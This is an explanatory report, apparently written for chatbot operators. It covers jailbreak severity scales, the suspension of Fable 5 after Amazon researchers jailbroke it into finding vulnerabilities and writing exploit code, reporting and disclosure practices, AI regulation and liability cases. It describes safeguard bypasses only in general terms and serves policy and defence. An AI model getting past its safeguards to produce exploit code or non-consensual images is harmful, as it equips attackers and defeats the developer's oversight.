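Capability gain depends on whether the output would help an expert in cyberattacks, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled a person has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that takes a prompting specialist 200 attempts but then produces work most professional hackers couldn't do would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization. Unreliable output lowers capability gain. If a model lists 50 supposed flaws and only two are real, the attacker still needs the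 expertise to pick out those two.

The assessor adds the four scores to get an initial level, unless the capability gain is zero. In that case, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0. Without this rule, a jailbreak could get a high rating even though it gives an attacker nothing new. For example, suppose thousands of people have shared a prompt that gets a model to recite facts from any security textbook. The prompt would score high on three axes because it is broad, easy to use and public.

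Adding the four scores can also make a dangerous jailbreak look minor. If researchers spend months finding a technique that reveals one devastating flaw, and keep it secret, the technique may score close to zero on three axes. Anthropic therefore lets assessors raise the calculated level but not lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough to require a response, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the jailbreak is worse when combined with another unresolved one. Barring reductions also makes it somewhat harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing finding, but the developer still chooses the four scores.

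### The same jailbreak on two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging program that much business software used. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the capability gain would have been high, because attackers could have broken into systems that nobody knew were vulnerable. A technique that found only this flaw would score zero for breadth, but an assessor could still raise the final level, because one of Anthropic's reasons for doing so is a new, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software.

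Now suppose someone uses the same technique today and the model gives the same answer. Every vulnerability scanner already detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero. The assessor therefore stops at the first axis and records CJS-0.

Log4Shell can still do damage at a company that never installed the patch, but the scale doesn't count that damage because it measures only what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools. A rating may therefore fall as other tools catch up, or rise suddenly if someone posts a secret technique online, so an operator should rate unresolved jailbreaks again when either happens.

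### The CNAS axes and the search for a standard

On 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's draft, CNAS published its own four axes for rating jailbreaks. They cover all kinds of jailbreak, including those that help with chemical or biological weapons.

| What the assessor wants to know | CJS | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of request does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
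| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponization | Partly covered by diffusion |
| How many people could get it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |
| Does it work over long conversations and on agents? | No separate axis | Depth |

Depth is the most useful addition. A jailbreak that works for one answer may produce attack code, while one that keeps working on an agent could let it carry out many steps of an attack. An assessor using the CJS scale might count depth under capability gain, but recording it separately would make it harder to miss. However, CNAS gives no scores or levels, so two assessors could agree on every axis and still disagree about how urgent the jailbreak is.

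The two schemes also differ in who is in charge. Under CNAS's proposal, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency would run a standing process to reproduce each reported jailbreak, test it on models across the industry and rate it. They would also meet developers every month to review whether attackers or defenders were ahead. Anthropic presents its scale as a common language for developers and governments, which leaves open whose score counts when they disagree.

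According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic modelled its scale on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to develop the CJS draft. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also proposed a CVSS-style rating system. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, according to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026). Those criteria are close to three of the CJS axes, so the large developers seem to be moving towards similar measures. But the Forum's system is still a proposal, and a shared score wouldn't by itself commit a developer or a government to a particular response.

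### How Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. It had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards in the month before the launch. Within days of the release, US officials learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability.

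According to CNAS, the Commerce Department issued an export control directive on 12 June after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access to the model. It was the first use of such powers to restrict an AI model. The directive barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's staff.

The directive arrived at 5.21 p.m. Eastern Time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It took effect immediately. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

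Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic reviewed the evidence with the government and Amazon, and trained the new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Tom's Hardware reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the government lifted the controls. On 26 June, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back first, despite having fewer safeguards, because Anthropic could limit it to organisations that the government had approved.

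### The case for the directive and the case against

The government had reason to worry about more than the flaws in Amazon's report. Anthropic says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Fable 5 is the same model with more safeguards, so a serious failure of those safeguards could have given the public access to abilities Anthropic had reserved for trusted partners. The administration said the report came from a "highly credible trusted partner", and AISI's testers had jailbroken the model before launch.

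Officials also had to act before they knew whether the technique would work on major flaws. The researchers had shown only that it worked on some minor ones. Anthropic could restore access to the model later, but nobody could take back an attack tool once a criminal had it.

Anthropic's strongest evidence against the directive is its comparison with other models. In its tests, weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and its own Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. All eight models it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Kimi comes from a Chinese company, so the directive could not have kept this capability from foreign attackers.

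Anthropic also objected to the standard the directive seemed to set. It suspects that no developer can yet prevent every narrow jailbreak, so if one such finding justified a recall, the government would have to stop nearly every new release. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be transparent, set out in law and based on technical facts.

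The comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report gave attackers little or nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the technique might have unblocked. Testers would have to try the technique on problems that only Mythos 5 can solve to find out. Anthropic says the technique exposed none of Mythos 5's unique abilities. It also says CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

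Anthropic's account also became less reassuring in one respect. On 12 June, it said the demonstration had identified a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. On 30 June, it added that the model had written exploit code in one case. It called the reported behaviour routine defensive work that the safeguards block only out of caution. But in July it classified writing exploits as high-risk dual use, which Fable 5 is supposed to refuse. The safeguards had therefore failed to block something they were meant to block, even if the failure gave attackers no advantage.

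If the comparison is right, the jailbreak added almost no capability and might rate only CJS-0. That would be a fair use of the scale, but it can't settle the argument, because Anthropic drafted the scale in response to this dispute. Measuring gain against other AI models also means that once several developers have released a dangerous ability, each can point to the others and rate a jailbreak that unblocks it as harmless. Each jailbreak may add little risk while the total risk from all the models is large.

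The comparison also raises doubts about the fix. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which had matched Fable 5's results, so the new classifier may have denied attackers very little while interrupting a larger number of honest programmers. Those interruptions would be justified if the technique could have been extended to harder problems.

CNAS criticizes the government for having no established way to find out how serious the jailbreak was, and so taking a widely used model offline before it knew. CNAS doesn't say whether the directive was justified. It wants stronger responses for higher risks, and lists several that stop short of cutting off the public, including a patch and access limited to verified users.

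On the public evidence, the response was out of proportion to what Amazon's researchers had demonstrated. Nationality was also a poor basis for it, since an American criminal could misuse the jailbreak as easily as a foreign one. A pause of a few days, while testers tried the technique on harder problems, would have been easier to defend. The government may have had unpublished evidence. CNAS mentions jailbreak reports from several other companies, whereas Anthropic understood that officials had received only one report.

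Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to its most capable models, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and the chance to test new safeguards independently. These commitments should help officials judge the next jailbreak report faster, but they are voluntary and cover only one developer.

### Why researchers may not report what they find

Amazon is a large company and its researchers' report quickly reached the government, but an independent researcher may struggle to get any reply. In October 2025, Rich Barton-Cooper emailed xAI, now SpaceXAI, about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the company's model had given instructions for a chemical weapon. He and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, write in AI Frontiers that he received only an automated response.

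They report that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with specific routes for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. Google argues that jailbreaks need long-term work across several disciplines and relies on the feedback buttons in its products. A researcher can use a thumbs-down to flag a bad answer, but not to explain the technique that produced it.

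Researchers who report a real danger also risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats, because testing for harmful output usually breaks a developer's terms of use. Many companies offer safe harbour, a promise not to take action against people who look for security flaws in good faith, but it may not cover jailbreaks if the company excludes them from its security programme.

OpenAI and Anthropic run bounty programmes for reporting jailbreaks that involve chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers must apply and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to discuss jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them. It is unclear whether researchers may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

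Some secrecy is reasonable, because anyone who reads a working prompt can use it until the developer responds. But permanent secrecy hides how often safeguards fail and how long repairs take. It may also make leaks more likely, since a researcher who refuses to sign a confidentiality agreement has no safe alternative and may post the jailbreak online.

Developers also judge the reports they receive, often by criteria researchers can't see. A company that advertises how well its model resists attack has a reason to rate a successful jailbreak as minor. It may also fear that a written record of the problem could help someone sue it. Even FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers before release, finds that they dispute its severity ratings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

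Anthropic's new channel for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 avoids several of these problems. Anyone can use it without signing a non-disclosure agreement. They can also tell other affected developers, and can publish their findings after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic. But the channel doesn't pay for reports, and it covers only cybersecurity. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that Anthropic opened it because of government pressure over Fable 5, since its programme for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction is still closed.

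### Proposals for better disclosure

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to accept reports all year and publish their rating criteria. Researchers could appeal to an independent expert, and a developer that overruled the expert would need its leadership's approval and would have to include the decision in published statistics. Non-disclosure agreements would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but researchers could warn governments and other developers, and could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period.

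This division would keep the dangerous details private without letting a developer hide the problem indefinitely. A deadline for publishing everything would be riskier, because some weaknesses may take a long time to fix. But even a general description can give skilled attackers a clue, so the parties would still have to decide how much to reveal in each case.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports, rate them, alert every affected developer at once and pay researchers from an industry-supported fund. They model it on CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated the repair and disclosure of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into CERT/CC's process, though it will help only if developers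 respond to the reports.

A clearinghouse would make it harder for a developer to suppress a report and would save researchers from contacting each company separately. It would also hold a collection of working jailbreaks that criminals and foreign intelligence services would want to steal. It could reduce that risk by keeping prompts encrypted, giving each developer only the prompts that affect its models, and deleting them once they no longer work.

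An operator can improve its own process before any of this exists. It can promise in writing not to ban or sue people who test its service in good faith, promptly report what they find, and don't use or share the harmful output. It can also commit to replying within two working days, giving a severity rating with reasons within two weeks, and letting an outside expert hear appeals. If it needs more time for a fix, it can tell the researcher why and set a new date.

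## Meeting the operator's regulatory duties

An operator that tests its safeguards thoroughly and answers every jailbreak report can still break the law, for example by failing to publish a suicide-prevention protocol. Legal duties relating to overreliance and jailbreaking are spread across laws on AI, online platforms, consumer protection and child safety, and most of these duties bind only some operators.

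### Working out which rules apply

An operator can narrow the list by establishing its role, where its users are, who they are and how capable the model is.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers from deployers. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. If a start-up builds a chatbot on another company's model, the start-up is the chatbot's provider and the other company is the model's provider. A law firm whose staff use the chatbot is a deployer, but its individual lawyers are not.

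Which rules apply usually depends more on where the users are than on where the company is. The AI Act covers a provider outside the EU if people in the EU use its system's output. Incidental or unforeseeable use there should not by itself bring a provider under the Act, according to the law firm Mishcon's *What the EU's final AI transparency guidelines mean for providers and deployers* (2026). California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, covers anyone who offers such a chatbot to a user in the state.

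Some duties depend on who the users are. Several laws add protections for minors, and others protect patients. For example, California's AB 3030 covers clinics that use generative AI to write to patients about their health. Each message must include a disclaimer and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has reviewed it.

The heaviest duties on jailbreaks fall on the developers of the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, and California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26. Most platform operators that use someone else's model fall outside these rules but still depend on the developer's compliance.

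### Dates and fines under the AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed some of the AI Act's duties and added others. The main dates are now:

- **2 February 2025:** the first bans, including those on harmful manipulation, and a duty to support staff's understanding of AI
- **2 August 2025:** duties for developers of general-purpose models
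- **2 August 2026:** duties to tell people about AI, and the start of enforcement for most rules already in force
- **2 December 2026:** a ban on systems that produce sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material, and the end of a grace period for marking AI-generated content
- **2 December 2027:** duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring
- **2 August 2028:** duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices

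The high-risk duties were due to take effect in August 2026. The EU delayed them partly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. An October 2026 update to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of these standards, on quality management, had appeared.

The Omnibus also exempts a high-risk system that is already on the market when the duties for it take effect, until its design changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Chatbots change often, so an operator that relies on this exemption should decide in advance which model updates would end it, and record why.

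According to *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026), the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover for a banned practice, and €15 million or 3% for a breach of the transparency duties. The limit is the higher of the two amounts for large companies and the lower for small and medium-sized companies. The Omnibus extends the lower limit to somewhat bigger firms, except for banned practices.

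### Telling people that they are talking to AI

*Article 50*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI, at the latest when the interaction starts. Providers don't have to give notice if this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. Mishcon reports that the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) limit this exception to cases with "almost no doubt left", such as AI coding assistants, and do not extend it to AI-powered companion pets.

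The European Commission approved the content of the draft guidelines on 20 July 2026, but they apply only once it has formally adopted them in every EU language, according to its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026). The duty itself has applied since 2 August.

The Commission says the notice will help people calibrate their trust in the content, but there is little evidence for that. In the experiment on personal conflicts by Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, a banner saying that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect. A user who already knows she is talking to ChatGPT learns nothing from the notice about whether its answer is right. The duty is easier to defend as a protection against deception, since people have a reason to know whether they are confiding in a person.

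Under the guidelines, one prominent notice will usually be enough, but riskier situations are likely to need periodic reminders and notices suited to the context, particularly if users are vulnerable. Such a notice could be more useful than a banner. For example, when a user asks about a dose, a chatbot might warn that it often confuses adult and child doses. Cabrera and colleagues found that similar warnings about known weak spots helped people find errors.

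Article 50 also requires providers to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. The marks may help people who come across the material later, but they don't show whether it is accurate. Source code is exempt, so programmers can't rely on a mark to warn them about an invented package.

Another part of the article comes closer to requiring verification. A deployer that publishes AI-generated text to inform the public about matters such as health or politics has to label it, unless someone has reviewed the text and a person or company takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check doesn't count as review. According to the European Commission, the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and has to examine the substance. A publisher that wants to omit the label therefore has a reason to pay for a real check.

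### Human oversight and accuracy

The AI Act mentions overreliance in its rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires a provider to design such a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret and override its output, and stop it. The provider must also enable them "to remain aware" of automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak target, since most people in one experiment by Jones and colleagues followed an assistant they had just watched fail repeatedly. *Automation bias in the AI Act* makes the related criticism that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider's manual explaining automation bias will be of little benefit to a bank that gives an employee 30 seconds for each loan decision.

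The power to override a system is useful only if people use it correctly. A provider could support its claim of effective oversight by planting errors in a test and reporting how many the overseers caught and how many correct outputs they rejected. Article 14 doesn't specify such a test, but an operator that runs one will have better evidence of effective oversight than a training certificate.

*Article 15* of the European Commission's text requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and providers to declare the systems' accuracy in the instructions for use. The declared figure doesn't measure how accurate people's decisions are when they use the system. In the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbots did much better alone than the people who used them, so even a correct accuracy figure could have made the chatbots seem safer than they were.

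Article 15 also requires a system to resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its weaknesses to alter its use or output. This wording fits prompt injection well but jailbreaking less well, because a jailbreaker is often a paying customer with permission to use the service, though not in that way. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal challenges and shortcomings in these provisions and in the corresponding ones for general-purpose models.

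The biggest gap is that medical advice given at home, one of the most dangerous settings for overreliance, can fall outside both articles. The high-risk category depends largely on the provider's intended use for a system, so a general chatbot does not qualify just because people ask it about their medicines. A company that markets the same chatbot for diagnosis is much more likely to be covered.

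A business customer can also become the provider of a high-risk system by adapting a general one, for instance to rank job applicants. Under the Omnibus, the original provider must then both disclose known limitations and failure modes and give technical access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Customers should look for that statement before they start building.

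All providers and deployers, including those with no high-risk system, must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI. The Omnibus weakened this duty, which originally required companies to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. They no longer have to guarantee any particular level. An operator can meet the duty by training its staff, even if the training does not reduce overreliance.

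### A ban that depends on safeguards

The AI Act's most direct rule on jailbreaks is the ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. It covers AI that produces child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A provider violates the ban by offering a system intended to produce such material. A provider also violates it by offering a system without reasonable and adequate safeguards if such output is foreseeable and reproducible without significant technical modification.

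Those safeguards have to "reliably prevent" the output, account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. Under the Omnibus's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, including when users try foreseeable ways around them. This is more workable than requiring safeguards to block every attempt, which probably no capable image generator could achieve. The preamble lists refusal training, classifiers, usage restrictions and abuse detection among the possible measures.

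This is close to what the evidence on jailbreaks supports. It would be very hard to defend leaving a jailbreak open for a month when anyone can copy it from the web. A deployer breaks the ban only if it uses a system for the purpose of making such material, so weak safeguards in a design studio's image tool don't make the studio liable under this rule.

Producing child sexual abuse material can be a crime even when the purpose is to test a system's safeguards. The preamble recognises red-teaming as a possible legitimate use, but whether a tester has a defence depends on national law. An operator should get legal advice before such a test, and may be able to learn enough by checking whether the safeguards block the request, without letting the system finish an image.

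### The most capable models

Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate each model with state-of-the-art methods and document their adversarial testing, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. The European Commission's *Recital 114* adds that they should do this particularly before first putting the model on the market, and that the testers may be internal or independent.

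The Act sets no minimum hours or pass mark for adversarial testing. GPT-5.6 did well against fixed attacks but badly against AISI's experts, so "state of the art" should mean tests by people who can adapt their attacks, even though a developer might argue that a fixed benchmark is adversarial testing.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Under it, developers should make their safeguards robust to jailbreaking and report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. First reports are due within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm to health. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. Following the code helps a developer show compliance, but it doesn't create the legal presumption of compliance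 that following a harmonised standard would.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models over the 10^26 threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. When they release a new model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and disclose how much outside evaluators were involved. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

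The same law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But its definition of an incident mostly requires actual harm, so a universal jailbreak that a researcher finds and nobody has misused would probably not count, though the best time to learn about it is before anyone misuses it. Amazon's report on Claude Fable 5 is probably an example.

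New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and, after amendments, closely resembles SB 53. It gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A developer covered by both laws can save effort by building its reporting process around the shorter deadline.

### Companion chatbots and dependence

The American states have gone further on emotional dependence. SB 243, also in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to:

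- tell users that the companion is AI, if a reasonable person might think otherwise
- maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, including referrals to crisis services
- remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break and that the companion isn't human
- take reasonable measures to stop the companion from showing those minors sexually explicit images or telling them to engage in sexual conduct

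From 1 July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they made in the previous calendar year. Injured users can sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more.

The crisis protocol is the most valuable of these duties because it applies when a user is in immediate danger. But the report counts referrals without recording whether anyone reached help. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were suicidal, that detection had improved, or that the software was flagging more people by mistake. The rules for minors depend on what the operator knows, which gives it a reason not to find out its users' ages.

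New York's AI companion law, in force since November 2025, requires a crisis protocol and reminders at least every three hours for users of all ages. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. Neither state has good evidence that reminders reduce dependence. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot's relationship-seeking behaviour increased attachment. Neither law restricts that behaviour for adults.

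The European Commission's *AI Act* lists harmful manipulation and exploitation of vulnerabilities among its banned practices. An AI companion that uses guilt to keep a lonely teenager talking could fall under either ban, but a regulator would have to show that it caused significant harm or was reasonably likely to, which may be difficult.

China has proposed the most direct rules on dependence. A December 2025 draft from the Cyberspace Administration of China would forbid companies from designing human-like services to replace users' social contacts or make users dependent. Companies would have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to pause after two hours, and have a person take over if a user explicitly mentioned suicide. The draft regulates the companion's design, which fits the evidence better than requiring a notice. But assessing every user's emotions would mean monitoring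 intimate conversations and would produce many false alarms.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices by chatbot operators, although it has no statute specific to chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children from companion chatbots. It has also acted on accuracy claims, finalising an order against DoNotPay in early 2025. The company had to pay $193,000 because it had advertised a "robot lawyer" without testing whether the service performed like a lawyer. An operator that advertises reliable answers should therefore keep the test results that support the claim.

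### Grok and the rules for online platforms

Around the start of 2026, users of X asked its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs, and it often did. Most users needed no jailbreak because the safeguards did not block plain requests. Several regulators opened investigations under different laws.

Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, began a formal investigation of X on 12 January under the Online Safety Act. It is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content before changing its service, and whether X removed such content quickly. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. The UK's data protection regulator and California's attorney general opened separate investigations.

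The Online Safety Act covers services where users share content with each other, search services and services that publish pornography. X is clearly covered. A chatbot that talks to one person at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography may not be, even if it gives the same harmful answer. The government said in February 2026 that it would close this gap, so an operator with British users should not rely on the gap.

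The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January under the Digital Services Act (DSA) and is investigating whether X assessed the risks of Grok before adding it to the platform. Under the DSA, platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess and reduce serious risks every year and pay for independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

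A chatbot can come under the DSA as part of a large platform, or as a large platform or search engine itself. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office then also supervises the chatbot's compliance with the AI Act, starting from the risk assessment and audit that the DSA requires. The operator of such a chatbot needs a single assessment, finished before launch, that covers both false answers and safeguard failures.

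### Whether federal law will displace state law

American operators also face a dispute over which of the state laws will survive. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and calling for a proposal that Congress could use to override them. Under the order, this proposal should leave state child-safety protections in place, so SB 243's rules for minors are a less likely target than SB 53.

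Supporters of a single federal rule argue that a small company can't follow 50 different laws. Opponents reply that overriding state laws before Congress has replaced them would leave users with no protection. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so operators have to keep following each law until Congress overrides it or a court blocks it. The federal government can also act without an AI statute, as it did in June 2026 when it used export controls for its directive on Fable 5.

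The table summarises the main rules and the proof each one demands.

| Rule | Main risk | What the company must be able to show | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overreliance | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Both | Declared accuracy and resistance to attack | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
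| AI Act, Article 50 | Overreliance, indirectly | Notices to users and marks on content | In force |
| AI Act, intimate-image ban | Jailbreaking | Tested safeguards and prompt repairs | In force since 2 December |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Jailbreaking | Documented adversarial testing and incident reports | In force |
| SB 53 (California) | Jailbreaking | A published framework, risk summaries and incident reports | In force |
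| RAISE Act (New York) | Jailbreaking | Much the same, with faster incident reports | From 1 January 2027 |
| SB 243 (California) | Dependence | A published crisis protocol, reminders and referral counts | In force; first report due from July 2027 |
| Companion law (New York) | Dependence | A crisis protocol and reminders | In force |
| DSA (EU) | Both | Risk assessments and independent audits | In force for designated services |
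| Online Safety Act (UK) | Jailbreaking | Risk assessments and prompt removal of illegal content | In force for covered services |

### Example: a companion app in California and France

Suppose a start-up with 60 employees and a turnover of €10 million runs a companion app with users in California and France. Another company developed the model it uses. The companion remembers past conversations and can create pictures. Some users are 16 or 17.

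The start-up is the provider of the app under the AI Act and an operator under SB 243. It did not train the model, so SB 53 and Article 55 bind the model's developer instead. Light retraining to give the companion a personality wouldn't change that in the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model only if it used more than a third of the original training compute. Because different companies made the app and the model, French authorities, not the AI Office, would supervise the app.

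The start-up first adds a notice at the beginning of the first conversation saying that the companion is AI. The notice is easy to add, and the exception for cases where this is obvious is narrow. The start-up also shows the three-hourly reminder to all minors in California and the EU. California requires it, and the EU guidelines suggest reminders for vulnerable users. The start-up doesn't expect the reminders to reduce dependence much, so it also stops the companion from objecting when users say goodbye.

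Next, the start-up writes and publishes a crisis protocol. Californians see the 988 line and French users see 3114, the national suicide-prevention number. The start-up has to log every referral from January 2026, because the report due from July 2027 covers the whole of 2026. It keeps counts by date and country, and stores conversations separately under stricter access controls.

The pictures carry the greatest legal risk. A user could upload a photograph of a former girlfriend and ask for a nude version. The developer's model may block the request, but the start-up is still responsible for the app it sells. The start-up therefore removes photo uploads, which the app doesn't need, and blocks requests for sexual pictures of named people. It then hires testers to try to bypass the blocks, records what they find and sets a deadline for fixing any problems. It also checks that the developer's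 software marks the pictures and text as AI-generated, since the grace period for older systems has ended.

The start-up needs information from the developer to meet many of these duties. The Omnibus's duty to disclose failure modes does not apply, because the app is not a high-risk system. The start-up therefore negotiates a contract that requires the developer to report relevant jailbreaks within two days, give notice before changing the model and name an emergency contact.

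Data protection law also applies, because people tell a companion about their health and sex lives. Italy's regulator fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million in 2025, partly for failing to verify users' ages. The start-up limits how long it keeps conversations. It also estimates users' ages, which will give it the knowledge that triggers SB 243's duties towards minors.

As a small company, the start-up faces a maximum AI Act fine of €700,000 for breaking the image ban and €300,000 for failing to give the notice. In California, 500 injured users with one violation each could claim at least $500,000. The start-up should fix the pictures and the crisis protocol before refining its notices, because failures there could also do the most harm to people.

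## Liability when users are harmed

A regulator can fine an operator for omitting a required notice even if nobody was harmed. A harmed user can sue the operator for compensation, but usually has to prove more than that the operator broke a rule.

### What a claimant has to prove

In a negligence claim, the plaintiff has to show that the company owed her a duty of care, that it failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused her a kind of harm the law compensates. In a strict product liability claim, she has to show that the product was defective, but not that the company was careless. A product may be defective, for example, because it lacked a feasible safety feature or a warning about a danger the company knew or should have known about.

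| Element | Trusted wrong answer | Bypassed safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | Fairly easy to show if a company was answering its own customer | Harder to show if the victim never used the service |
| Fault or defect | The company did too little to make its answers accurate, or the service was unreasonably unsafe | The safeguards were weaker than they reasonably should have been |
| Causation | The claimant believed the answer and would otherwise have acted differently | The output contributed to the harm, and the user's own choices don't relieve the company of responsibility |
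| Damage | Often a small financial loss, sometimes an injury | Often a death, an injury or a large theft |

Causation is especially difficult to prove after a jailbreak. Suppose a thief jailbreaks a chatbot to write malware and uses the malware to empty a stranger's bank account. If he could have downloaded equivalent malware elsewhere, the operator can argue that the jailbreak made no difference. Security staff's estimates of how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's capabilities may therefore also matter in court. Stanford HAI's *Who Is Liable When Generative AI Says Something Harmful?* (2023) adds that a developer could argue that a user who bypassed its safeguards broke the causal link to the harm.

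The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

An operator will find it harder to claim ignorance once someone has told it about a particular user. In April 2026, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that a California judge ordered the company to keep the man's account suspended until a further hearing. The order did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

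### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a user who trusted a chatbot's wrong answer involves Air Canada. On 11 November 2022, Jake Moffatt went to the airline's website to book a last-minute flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot there told him he could travel first and apply for the cheaper bereavement fare within 90 days. He paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on 17 November, according to Hong and Foster, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*.

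Air Canada refused because its policy did not allow applications after travel. It admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that the answer had linked to the correct policy, as Business Law Today recounts. Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the claim "a remarkable submission". Nobody can sue a chatbot or collect money from it, so the argument would have left Moffatt without a remedy. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

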